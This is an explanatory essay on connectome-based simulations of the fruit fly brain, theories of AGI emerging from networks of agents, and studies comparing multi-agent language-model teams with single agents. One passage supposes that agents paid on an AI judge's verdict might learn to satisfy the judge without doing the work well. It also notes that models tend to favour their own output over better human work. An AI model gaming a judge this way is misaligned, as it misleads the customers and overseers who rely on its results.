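Altogether, 91% of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check agreed with experiments, or 84% without the table's results. These figures mostly count yes-or-no predictions about which neurons respond or matter in two well-studied circuits, not how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces. The researchers don't expect the exact firing rates to be right. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 of the 127,400 neurons, so the tests provide little evidence about the rest of the brain.

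The model's neurons never fire without input, so inhibiting a quiet one has no effect, whereas in a real brain it might release other cells from inhibition. The model therefore missed the role of a neuron type called Phantom, which probably promotes feeding in this way. It was also wrong about a type called Usnea, which seems to rely on chemical signals that the model leaves out.

Another 2024 model, of the fly's visual system, had more values to adjust. Machine Learning for Science (2024), an account by its developers, explains that they started with the wiring and guesses for 735 unknown values, then trained the model to detect motion in videos. The trained model then predicted the activity of neurons in living flies. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, it accurately predicts which neurons respond to different things the fly sees. In both models, real wiring and fairly crude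 assumptions were enough to predict much about circuits that scientists already understood quite well.

### Eon's fly in a simulated body

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Its video shows a simulated fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae, and then eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The team combined Shiu's brain model, the visual model and an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program goes through the same loop:

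1. Events in the simulated world activate sensory neurons. Contact with sugar activates taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how this activity spreads.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons and turns it into simple commands. Two types, DNa01 and DNa02, control turning, and another, oDN1, controls forward speed. MN9 triggers feeding.
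4. Separate controllers carry out the commands, and the body's movement changes what the fly senses next.

The team chose the links between brain and body by hand, including how strongly each output neuron affects movement. The model uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from a fly's brain to its nerve cord, and it has no nerve cord. The controllers that move the legs learned to walk by imitating real flies. Visual signals reach the brain model, but Eon Systems calls them somewhat "decorative" because they have little effect on what the simulated fly does.

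The company compares its output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict a lot about the car without simulating the engine. This is a reasonable way to build a demonstration, but the fly's realistic gait is no evidence that the brain model is accurate, just as a smooth engine is no evidence of who is driving. The best evidence for the brain model is still the tests that Shiu and colleagues ran before the model was connected to a body.

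Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). In the same article, neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga said that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

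Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington released *The digital sphinx* (2026), which made a similar point by experiment. They connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body. They fed random combinations of signals about the fly's posture and movement to the model's sensory neurons, and an artificial network converted the activity of its motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. They trained only this artificial network, using reinforcement learning to make the legs move like a real fly's.

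The fly model walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, and a worm's whole nervous system has fewer neurons than a fly uses just to control its legs.

Training fits a function that converts the activity of the worm's neurons at each moment into forces at the fly's leg joints. If that activity carries enough information about the fly's current posture and movement, a function that gives the right forces is likely to exist even though the activity comes from the wrong animal, and a powerful training method can find it. Lifelike behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a faithful copy whenever a trained component connects the copied brain to the body.

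*Innate Orientating Behavior of a Multi-Legged Robot* had already used a simulated worm nervous system to steer a legged robot. That project aimed to build a useful robot, whereas Brunton's team wanted a model that looked right but had no scientific meaning.

The journal eLife published the paper with three reviews, which broadly support the warning but find gaps in the work. One reviewer wanted the team to replace the worm's wiring with a shuffled or random version, because the paper claims, without testing it, that a random network would do equally well. That reviewer also complained that the paper largely ignores earlier attempts to model the worm itself. Two reviewers suspected that the worm's contribution was meaningful. Walking and a worm's wriggling are both rhythmic, so the trained network may have adapted a real biological rhythm. If so, the same method might fail on a task like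 finding a route by sight.

The missing control doesn't weaken the main conclusion, because a single example of realistic walking with the wrong brain shows that we can't identify the right brain by how realistically a model walks. The control matters more for explaining why the sphinx works. The third reviewer raised the most difficult question, asking how the team could have discovered that the model was useless if they hadn't known from the start.

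### Does the real wiring help?

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University ran the kind of comparison that the sphinx lacked, though with a fly's wiring. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* describes a controller in which signals can pass between simulated neurons only where the fly's brain has connections. Those connections stay fixed while training adjusts the layers that bring in sensory information and send out commands, a shared rule for updating the neurons, and some settings for each neuron. The controller first learns to imitate one that can already walk, then improves through reinforcement learning.

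The researchers trained other networks in the same way. In the rewired network, each neuron kept the same number of incoming and outgoing connections but had different partners. The random network kept only the total numbers of neurons and connections. The table shows the average angle between the fly's body and the intended direction.

| Network | Error when walking straight at 2 cm/s | Error in the sharpest turn tested |
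|---|---|---|
| Real wiring, with connection strengths | 5.0° | 8.3° |
| Real wiring, all connections equal | 4.9° | 11.0° |
| Rewired, all connections equal | 7.8° | 13.6° |
| Random, all connections equal | 12.1° | 125.4° |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.8° | 13.9° |

The fairest comparison is between the second and third rows, because the altered networks had no information about connection strength. The real wiring still does better, by about three degrees in both conditions, so it seems to contain something useful for controlling a fly's body. A completely random network can't handle sharp turns.

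This doesn't make the controller a faithful copy. Jin and colleagues treat the neurotransmitter glutamate as excitatory, while Shiu and colleagues treat it as inhibitory, as earlier experiments on flies suggest. When Shiu's team treated it as excitatory instead, their model no longer predicted that bitter tastes suppress feeding. About a quarter of the neurons in the map probably release glutamate, so the controller may treat many inhibitory neurons as excitatory. It still beat every altered network, so training can evidently compensate for a large biological error.

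### New maps, and flies that play Doom

The controllers in Eon's fly and in the Tsinghua model stand in for the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Until recently, researchers had mapped the brain and the nerve cord only in separate flies. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published in Nature in June 2026, presents the first of two maps that join them. The map covers about 156,000 neurons of one female fly, but only 18% of its synapses have an identified cell on both sides.

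The map suggests that leaving out the nerve cord is a serious omission. Sensory neurons in a body part generally have the strongest influence on that part's motor neurons, forming local loops. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* quotes Rachel Wilson, a neurobiologist who helped make the map, as saying that these loops probably drive most actions, while the brain's cognitive regions act more like supervisors. These conclusions are inferred from anatomy, and the paper describing the map calls its influence scores "no substitute for experiments".

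A map of a male fly's central nervous system followed in September. It contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*). Januszewski and Jain (2026) call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons in *A connectomics milestone*.

Within days, hobbyists had posted videos of the male fly's brain apparently playing Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose source code was available and found that most had no working loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber demonstration's creator admitted that it was overtrained on a single song and made little use of what the fly saw. Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the wiring,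 and Mineault writes that in those cases "the connectome is beside the point". Mineault nonetheless thinks some real science may come out of the craze.

*科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, a Chinese news report by 许 (2026), describes a more serious attempt to use the nerve cord in a model, which Mason McGill of the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia presented at a neuroscience conference in November. The team connected each of 96 leg muscles in a simulated body to the motor neurons that make it contract, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to their corresponding neurons. When they prompted the simulated fly to walk left or right, the neurons running down from its brain became active in patterns like those of living flies making similar movements. Activating the same neurons during a forward walk made it turn.

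This is better evidence than a realistic gait because it concerns what happens inside the nervous system. But the model still relies on machine learning to fill in what the map leaves out, so it also needs to be compared with versions whose wiring has been altered.

### Models that don't learn

Flies can learn to avoid a smell that came with an electric shock. When the shock arrives, certain dopamine-releasing neurons change the strength of synapses that were active at the time. In Shiu's model, dopamine neurons only excite other cells, and connection strengths never change. Eon Systems lists learning among the features its fly largely lacks.

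The Tsinghua controller improves with practice only because an outside training program adjusts it. A fly has to learn with its own neurons, and an emulated person would have to do the same to learn a new job.

Some of the hobbyists tried to add learning. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly’s Brain* (2026) reports that the Doom project stimulates two dopamine neurons whenever the player takes damage. The model can learn from this only if the software also contains a rule for changing synapses, which the wiring map doesn't supply. Another hobbyist, Downes, connected the male fly's wiring to the video game Pong in *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn’t Learn* (2026), and the model didn't learn to play. Downes wonders whether fly brains are incapable of learning Pong, but this experiment can't settle that, because a model with a missing or incorrect learning rule would also fail.

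Researchers may be able to find such rules one circuit at a time. Januszewski and Jain describe a wiring map of part of the hindbrain of the elephantnose fish, where neurons learn to predict sensory signals. The team combined the map with other information to produce what they call the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. The model covers one specialised circuit, and nobody knows how many rules a whole brain uses.

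### Tests that a puppet would fail

Silencing tests partly answer the reviewer who asked how anyone could tell that a model was useless. If silencing a certain neuron makes a living fly veer left, silencing the same neuron in a faithful model should make it veer left too. Researchers can't run this test on the digital sphinx, because none of its neurons corresponds to one in a fly. They could run it on a model with the right neurons but the wrong dynamics, and the model would probably fail many such tests.

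When most neurons have no effect, always predicting "no effect" can look impressive, as Shiu's data show. A model should therefore have to beat that guess, as well as versions of itself with shuffled wiring. It should also be tested on experiments that nobody used to build or train it, because a flexible model could otherwise match the results the way the sphinx matched a fly's gait.

Researchers have checked many more connections at once in the worm by stimulating neurons one by one and recording the rest. Until recently, a mismatch between a model and the recordings could always be attributed to differences between animals, because the wiring and the recordings came from different ones. Januszewski and Jain describe a preliminary dataset, Fish Fire&Wire, with both from the same zebrafish larva, which rules out that explanation.

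To test learning, researchers could give a living fly and its model the same experience, such as a smell followed by a shock, and see whether both then avoid the smell. They could repeat the test with the relevant dopamine neurons silenced during training. A faithful model should then fail to learn, as the fly does, but still be able to smell and walk.

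## How could general intelligence arise in a network when no part of it has it?

A network can have abilities that none of its parts has. A fly can find food, for example, though no single neuron in it can. But not every large network will have such abilities. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to arrange the fly's neurons, and most ways of connecting its 140,000 neurons would do nothing useful.

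People who expect AGI to come from a network of machines have meant different things by it. In the 1990s, some thought the internet might become intelligent without anyone planning it. The engineer Eric Drexler argues that a large enough collection of specialised programs could do everything a general system could. Researchers at Google DeepMind think AI agents that delegate and trade work might reach AGI together before any single agent does. The internet has not become intelligent, but that is only weak evidence against the other two ideas.

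### The internet as a mind

Vinge's 1993 essay suggested that a large network and its users might "wake up". Vinge thought the internet was advancing faster than the other ways the essay listed of combining people with computers, and that it might produce superhuman intelligence first. The essay's evidence included Usenet, an early system of discussion groups where the people who ran computer systems helped each other solve problems. Vinge thought those systems would have collapsed under their own complexity without this "group mind". But the intelligence in this example came from the people, and the network only let them share it.

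Goertzel's mid-1990s essay *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence* went further and predicted a "global Web mind" that would at first be separate from people. Part of the argument was about computing power. Suppose engineers spent three years building a machine from 100,000 of the best available chips. If chip speeds doubled every 18 months, the finished machine would match only 25,000 of the latest chips. The web avoids this problem because people keep adding new computers to it. Each web page could run a program and act roughly like a small group of neurons, with links as the synapses.

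But Goertzel thought the parts needed "clever organization" as well as connection. In his view, connecting an arbitrary population of agents was no more likely to produce a mind than wiring together pieces of cortex "willy-nilly".

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen similarly complained, in *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, that no proposal had yet clearly explained how such a network would learn, think or solve problems. Heylighen and Bollen tried to fill this gap in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (1996). In their design, links that many people follow grow stronger and neglected ones weaken, much as synapses do. If people often go from page A to B and then to C, the software tries out a direct link from A to C and keeps it if people use it. They tested this on a small web of randomly connected words, which turned into a network of related meanings as people chose which links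 to follow.

A search of this web would work by spreading activation. The search words start with some activation, which passes along the links to other pages. The activation of page j is

aⱼ = Σ aᵢ × wᵢⱼ

where aᵢ is the activation of each page i that links to it and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link. Heylighen and Bollen imagine someone whose dog keeps licking a mirror. A search for "dog", "licking" and "mirror" may find nothing, but activation spreads to "animal", "touching" and "glass". If each search word starts at 1 and those three links have strengths of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, a page with full-strength links from all three broader concepts scores 1.8, while a page linked only from "animal" scores 0.6. The search could therefore find a report that some animals like touching glass, even if it used none of the original words.

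This is a good design for a search engine, and many websites now learn from what their users click. But the links improve only because people judge which ones are useful. Heylighen and Bollen accepted that the web of their time couldn't learn on its own. They hoped it would eventually discover new concepts and rules by itself, but nobody had yet integrated the techniques they listed for this.

The internet has since grown from tens of millions of users to billions without showing any sign of becoming generally intelligent. Its largest contribution to AGI so far has been the text that companies copied from it to train language models.

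### Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a network that people would build on purpose. Its parts are services, meaning tasks that a program performs for a user or another program, such as translating a letter or recognising a face. Programs can combine simple services into complex ones, and some services only coordinate others.

Drexler takes a modern company as his model. Organic chemistry and financial management have little in common, so different people can learn them at the same time, and whoever coordinates their work needs only a little of each person's knowledge. A similar division of labour can arise inside a neural network. In a translation system from 2017, one component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of the system's thousands of small "expert" networks. The experts all had the same design but specialised during training.

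To match tasks with services, Drexler suggests describing both as lists of numbers and measuring how closely the lists point in the same direction:

similarity = (t · s) / (|t| × |s|)

Here t and s are the lists of numbers that represent the task and the service. The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator multiplies their lengths as vectors. Suppose the first number stands for translation and the second for chemistry, and translating a chemistry paper is (0.8, 0.6). A general translation service at (1, 0) scores 0.80, a chemistry service at (0, 1) scores 0.60, and a service that specialises in translating scientific papers, at (1, 1), scores 0.99. Real systems learn lists of tens to thousands of numbers, which rarely have such simple meanings.

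If no existing service suits the job well, the network creates a new one. It first uses a system that can train services on demand. If that fails, it uses slower and more expensive automated research to find new network designs, training methods and data. The services are "comprehensive" because the network can add to them, whereas a fixed list would fail at jobs that nobody had foreseen. Drexler concludes that such a collection would itself be general artificial intelligence, without being a single agent with its own goals.

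If the services covered every task, the collection would meet any definition of AGI based on performance. The hardest part of the proposal is the service that develops other services. To handle any new task, it has to understand what the user wants, decide what would count as success and find a way to achieve it, which is much of what people mean by general intelligence. Drexler would divide this work too, with separate services for interpreting requests, suggesting designs and testing the results. That might work, but his report doesn't demonstrate it.

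Drexler's expectations about single systems have not held up well. In 2019, separate networks recognised faces, played Go, translated text and predicted the properties of molecules. Drexler found it difficult to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge. Within a few years, individual language models could translate, write programs and answer questions about chemistry. Many of them contain expert networks like those in the 2017 system, so specialisation has turned out to be useful, but much of it happens inside one model rather than between separate products.

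### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to agents built on language models. They call a group of agents a patchwork AGI if together the agents can do every task that people routinely do, but no single agent can do them all. They think such a group could arise without anyone intending it.

The agents would need complementary skills. They may differ in their underlying models, tools or access to information. Developers also often tailor the software around a model to one field, which can make the agent better in that field and worse elsewhere. Each task would go to the agent with the best skills or tools for it, and if no agent could do the whole task, one of them would split it up.

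To work together, agents from different companies need common protocols, or rules for exchanging messages. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives agents a standard way to connect to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol helps them find and communicate with each other. In a market, an agent could also pay another agent for a skill it lacks.

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial report:

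1. Agent A takes on the job and delegates the parts.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D runs code on the figures to analyse trends.
5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

In the paper's example, the group can do financial analysis although no member can, but only because each agent has a narrow role. A single agent that could search, read documents and run code could do all five steps, and many ordinary agents now have those tools. The example explains well how agents divide work, but it is poor evidence that general intelligence could emerge from delegation.

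The paper's economic argument is better. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses have a reason to use cheaper specialists where they can. Suppose a cheap agent charges $0.10 for a task and succeeds 95% of the time, while the best agent charges $5. Trying the cheap agent first and passing on only its failures costs, on average,

$0.10 + 0.05 × $5 = $0.35

plus the cost of checking the work. If checking is cheap, this saves more than 90%. Networks of specialised agents may therefore grow even if one model can do every task in them. But this makes the network cheaper than the best model, not more capable.

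Tomašev and colleagues think patchwork AGI could arrive gradually, as agents gain skills, or suddenly, when someone introduces a better system for distributing tasks. It may not need a central coordinator if agents can find and hire each other. If setting up agents and fitting them into existing businesses is expensive, the network would stay sparse and patchwork AGI would arrive later.

### Recognising a patchwork AGI

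A company can test a new model before releasing it, but a network of agents may have no launch date and no owner. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across enough areas to count as general. They would track the hardest tasks the best groups can complete and how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities. They would also look for "intelligence cores", stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of information.

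An intelligence core would be weak evidence by itself, since a busy payment system might look much the same. Comparing the group with its individual members is a much better test, provided that each member gets the same tools, time and computing budget as the group. Without that condition, the four agents in the financial example would pass simply because the paper gave each of them a different job.

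A network that includes people already contains general intelligence, which complicates the test. Tomašev and colleagues accept that human participation arguably makes the idea trivial. They would still count a network as a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if its agents set the objectives, coordinated the work, and hired people only for narrow expert tasks or physical jobs. A network whose agents paid someone to photograph a building could qualify, but one whose agents asked an architect what to build probably wouldn't. Vinge's network would also fail, because its users did most of the thinking. Some cases would remain unclear, since answering a narrow expert question can be the hardest part of a project.

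### Why a group can be right more often than its members

A group can outperform its members by dividing up work. It can also do so by cancelling out their mistakes, as the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. His theorem, the first that the encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* describes, concerns a majority vote between two options.

Suppose eleven judges are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, so that one judge's mistake makes no other judge's mistake more likely. The majority is right if at least six judges are right. The chance of that is

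P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k) ≈ 0.753

where k runs from 6 to 11 and C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. The group is therefore right about 75% of the time, although no member does better than 60%. With 101 judges, the figure is about 98%. But if each judge were right only 40% of the time, voting would make things worse, and a majority of eleven would be right only 25% of the time.

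The gain also depends heavily on voters making independent errors, which they rarely do. In every row of the table, each judge is right 60% of the time, and only the relationship between their errors changes.

| Judges' errors | 1 judge | 11 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| Partly shared | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Completely shared | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In the middle row, misleading evidence fools every judge in 30% of cases. In the other 70%, each judge is independently right six times out of seven. A majority vote among eleven judges corrects nearly all the independent errors but none of the shared ones, so the group's accuracy cannot exceed 70% however many judges are added. This fits a more realistic theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in which large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible.

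Copies of one language model are likely to share many errors because they have the same weights. Their answers can still differ, since a model usually chooses its words partly at random, and a vote among the copies can remove some of the errors this randomness causes. But voting doesn't help when every copy has learned the same falsehood. Using models from different companies should help, although these models learned from much of the same text.

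Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in using copies of one model as agents, because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes. They may well be right, but this similarity also makes a second opinion from a copy less valuable. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, warn that similar agents may all fail in the same way. They also describe an experiment in which agents with no individual bias developed a collective one by interacting, which shows that a network can acquire new faults as well as new abilities.

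A group can gain much more when it can check answers reliably, because then only one member has to be right. If each of 60 members has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. But if all 60 share a blind spot that makes success impossible, the chance is zero.

### Has intelligence always been social?

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that even human intelligence doesn't belong to individuals. They think earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation rather than better brains. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate work for longer than any member could. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the system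 did for the economy, and describe the system as "functionally more intelligent than he was".

Evans and colleagues see language models as the next step, because these models learn from a record of people communicating. They also report that the written reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1 resembles a debate in which different perspectives question and correct each other. Encouraging this kind of debate made the models more accurate, and training that rewarded only correct answers made it more common. They conclude that more powerful AI will come from richer societies of people and agents, and that the idea of a single giant mind is "almost certainly wrong".

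The history shows that groups can achieve things no individual could, but every human society consists of people who already have general intelligence, so it's no precedent for general intelligence arising among parts that lack it. The scribe could also raise children, settle arguments and learn a new trade, none of which the accounting system could do. Brains are a better precedent because no neuron is intelligent, but evolution and learning have organised brains thoroughly.

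The debates inside reasoning models can even support the opposite conclusion, that a society of separate agents may be unnecessary, because a single network writes every side of the argument. It's also hard to tell whether debate is essential to good reasoning or just a useful pattern that the models learned from the many arguments in human writing.

### Where would the goal and the training come from?

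A neural network improves only through training, and connecting computers provides neither a training program nor a goal. This seems a decisive objection to the idea that the internet could become generally intelligent by itself. In *The gathering swarm*, a 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Gharbawi argues that AGI could emerge from many narrow agents but concedes that existing examples lack the necessary "agency and intentionality".

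IEET's later *General Artificial Intelligence and the Global Brain* suggests that an AGI could act as the network's "central conscious theater" and make its thinking more unified and goal-directed. But the proposal can't explain how AGI arises in the first place, because it assumes that one already exists.

Drexler's services and the DeepMind agents don't need a goal of their own, because users can provide one. Most definitions of AGI require a system to be able to do what people can do when asked, but don't require it to want anything. The lack of a training signal is a bigger problem. According to Ferrarotti and colleagues, agents built on language models adapt to each other only through the text in their context window, and their weights don't change. Agents trained together by reinforcement learning do change their weights as they interact, but someone first has to design the rewards.

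A market might provide a partial substitute. Customers would stop hiring agents that did poor work, and developers would copy or improve the successful ones. But a payment provides much less information than a training program does. If Agent C misreads a company's revenue, D's analysis and A's summary will also be wrong, and a customer who refuses to pay may not know which agent to blame. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge assigning responsibility is hard even within one agent and probably harder across many. They suggest that AI judges could decide whether work meets a contract before the customer pays, but agents might then learn to satisfy the judge without doing the job well. Markets should therefore work best as a training signal for tasks whose results are easy to check, which are also the tasks where ordinary reinforcement learning works best.

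### Is this scaling under another name?

If the agents are already capable language models, most of the network's ability comes from scaling. The case for a patchwork also depends on the models having large gaps in their abilities. In describing those gaps, Tomašev and colleagues said most models could handle software tasks only up to about three hours long. The best models have since far exceeded that on METR's tests, and every such improvement leaves fewer tasks that need a group.

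A network also can't fill a gap that all its members share unless their interaction creates the missing ability. A database can store what a language model would forget. But the models that Epoch AI tested on tasks from its own staff's work tended to prefer their own output to better work by people, so a team of such models could easily agree on a bad report.

The network adds most when its parts have different abilities. Lean can't think of a proof, but it can check the ones Claude thinks of, which may contain mistakes. When Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Lean's checks let mathematicians trust the proof before anyone had read it all. But Lean is useful only for statements that someone can write in its language, and nearly all the partnership's generality came from Claude and Alpöge.

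## Do groups of AI agents do better than their best member?

A network of agents could in principle do things that none of its members can do alone. To find out whether real groups manage this, researchers compare a group with its best member. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, write the condition as

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ

where fᵢ is the result that agent i gets alone, g is the group's result, and I stands for the way the members interact. If the best of five agents solves 60% of a set of problems alone, the group has to solve more than 60%. Beating the average member isn't enough, because anyone could do that by asking only the best one.

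A fair comparison must also give the group and the single agent the same amount of computation. Five agents that each write 10,000 tokens use five times as much computation as one that does, and a single agent often does better too when it can write more.

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares each group with separate agents that cost the same in total. The group's score can be compared with that of one agent, with that of a majority vote among the separate agents, or with the chance that at least one of them is right. For five independent agents that are each right 30% of the time, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Even a perfect judge choosing among their answers couldn't do better, so a group that scores above 83% must have found some answers by interacting. This standard is very demanding, since most people who use AI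 agents don't have a perfect judge.

### Human groups

In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, various tasks, such as solving puzzles and brainstorming. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others, and the researchers called the underlying ability collective intelligence. It was related to how well members read other people's emotions and how evenly they shared the talking, and only weakly to the intelligence of the average or cleverest member.

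Other psychologists disputed this. In 2017, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the data and found only weak support for a single general ability. The same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported experiments in which the members' IQs explained most of the differences between groups. In 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues pooled 22 studies and again found a general ability, which depended more on how members worked together than on their individual skill.

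This dispute is about why some groups do better than others. A group could rank high on Woolley's measure and still do worse than its smartest member, so that comparison needs a separate test.

### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

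- In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and software joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, one agent divides up the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has an agent in charge, but the others can also message each other.

Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two sets of tasks, which left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. The researchers used the same prompts and tools for every arrangement and matched the computing budgets.

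| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Change with a centralised team | Change with an independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative, so +80.8% means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Across all teams and tasks, the average change was −0.3%.

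Financial analysis divides easily because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. To craft an object in Minecraft, however, an agent must look up the recipe, move the materials and craft the object, in that order. A team split this work into separate jobs for three agents, two of which were unnecessary, and used up its budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to the results. In it, adding agents changes performance in proportion to

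0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression reaches zero at P = 0.17, which they convert to a success rate of about 45%. Below that, a team should help; above it, the cost of coordination should outweigh any gain.

The table contains two exceptions to the 45% threshold. A single agent completed only 34.4% of the command-line tasks, yet a centralised team did much worse. Decentralised teams gained 5.6% on the office tasks, where the single agent was well above 45%. The true value of the 0.040 estimate could be zero or negative, so 45% is a rough guide at best.

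The full formula has 20 parameters and explains about 37% of the variation in results that were not used to fit it. A version using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. The formula is better at ranking the arrangements. It correctly predicted the best one for 87% of the held-back cases, though these came from the same six sets of tasks as the data used to fit it.

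One of those coordination measures, error amplification, estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause. It was 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, against 1 for a single agent. This doesn't mean that independent teams made 17 times as many mistakes. They failed 63% of the time, about 1.2 times as often as single agents, which failed 53% of the time. Once the researchers allowed for other differences between the arrangements, error amplification had no clear effect of its own on performance. An agent in charge may well catch mistakes, as the researchers suggest, but the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 is weak evidence for it. The independent teams were also easy to beat because they didn't vote, and voting can remove many independent errors, as Condorcet's theorem shows.

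The result most relevant to a patchwork of different agents comes from 13 teams that mixed models on the web research tasks. The centralised teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower, on average, than teams using only the stronger model, and the decentralised teams scored 2 points higher. But all the agents had the same tools and could find the same information, so they differed less than the members of a patchwork would.

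### Teams that serve customers

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, October 2026) tested the 45% rule on customer service. A language model played the customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company, revealing information gradually and sometimes asking for things the company's policy forbade. The team had three members, all running the same model. One planned and talked to the customer, one used the database and one advised on policy. The team's token limit was four times the number that was enough for three-quarters of the single agent's conversations.

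The single agent did better than the team in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and business, and tied in the other. The team scored 28 points lower on average in the main analysis. In two combinations the single agent succeeded only about a third of the time, so the rule predicted that a team would help, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

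However, the team had a serious design fault. The planning agent never saw the definitions of the database tools, and when it ordered a change, the database agent followed the order exactly only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi found a partial fix after seeing the results but didn't repeat the experiment. Their results are therefore strong evidence against this particular team but much weaker evidence against teams in general.

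Yang and Shi's criticisms of the rule itself don't depend on that team. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would help for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set that Kim and colleagues checked, but they used only 20 tasks for each combination. Yang and Shi simulated such a check and found that the rule would do that well only 4% of the time, even if the effect were real. They also point out that the original budgets matched only on average, and that centralised teams took about 28 turns per task, compared with 7 for single agents.

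Chance can also distort this comparison. Suppose a single agent and a team would both average 50% in the long run. If the agent happens to score 60% in a test, the team seems to do 10 points worse, and if it scores 40%, the team seems to do 10 points better. Plotting the team's gain against those same scores would make teams appear to help weak agents and hurt strong ones, even though they make no difference. Yang and Shi avoided this by using each model's scores with the other two businesses to measure its ability. With that measure, they couldn't tell whether a team's advantage shrinks as models improve.

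### When the members know different things

What the members know makes a large difference, because a message is of little use to an agent that already has the same information. In a test by He and colleagues, four copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, answered the same difficult science questions. The copies scored 89.9% when they debated and 90.9% when they used a shared message board, and neither method was clearly better than using one copy alone.

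The researchers then gave each copy only some of the facts needed for a decision. The facts given to every copy pointed to a wrong answer. When the copies passed on their private facts, they got 95.9% of the decisions right. For separate agents of the same total cost, the chance that at least one was right was only about 65%. After two rounds of ordinary debate, the copies got just 68.8% right, because they passed on conclusions drawn from incomplete facts.

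So a group can pass even the most demanding test. But a single copy with all the facts and the same budget scored 94.2%, so the group mainly overcame an obstacle the researchers had created. Similar obstacles exist outside the laboratory, where companies keep their data private and some collections of documents are too long for one agent to read. In a test with one such collection, three readers and a fourth agent that combined their findings scored 93.0%, while agents that had to organise themselves scored 20.0%.

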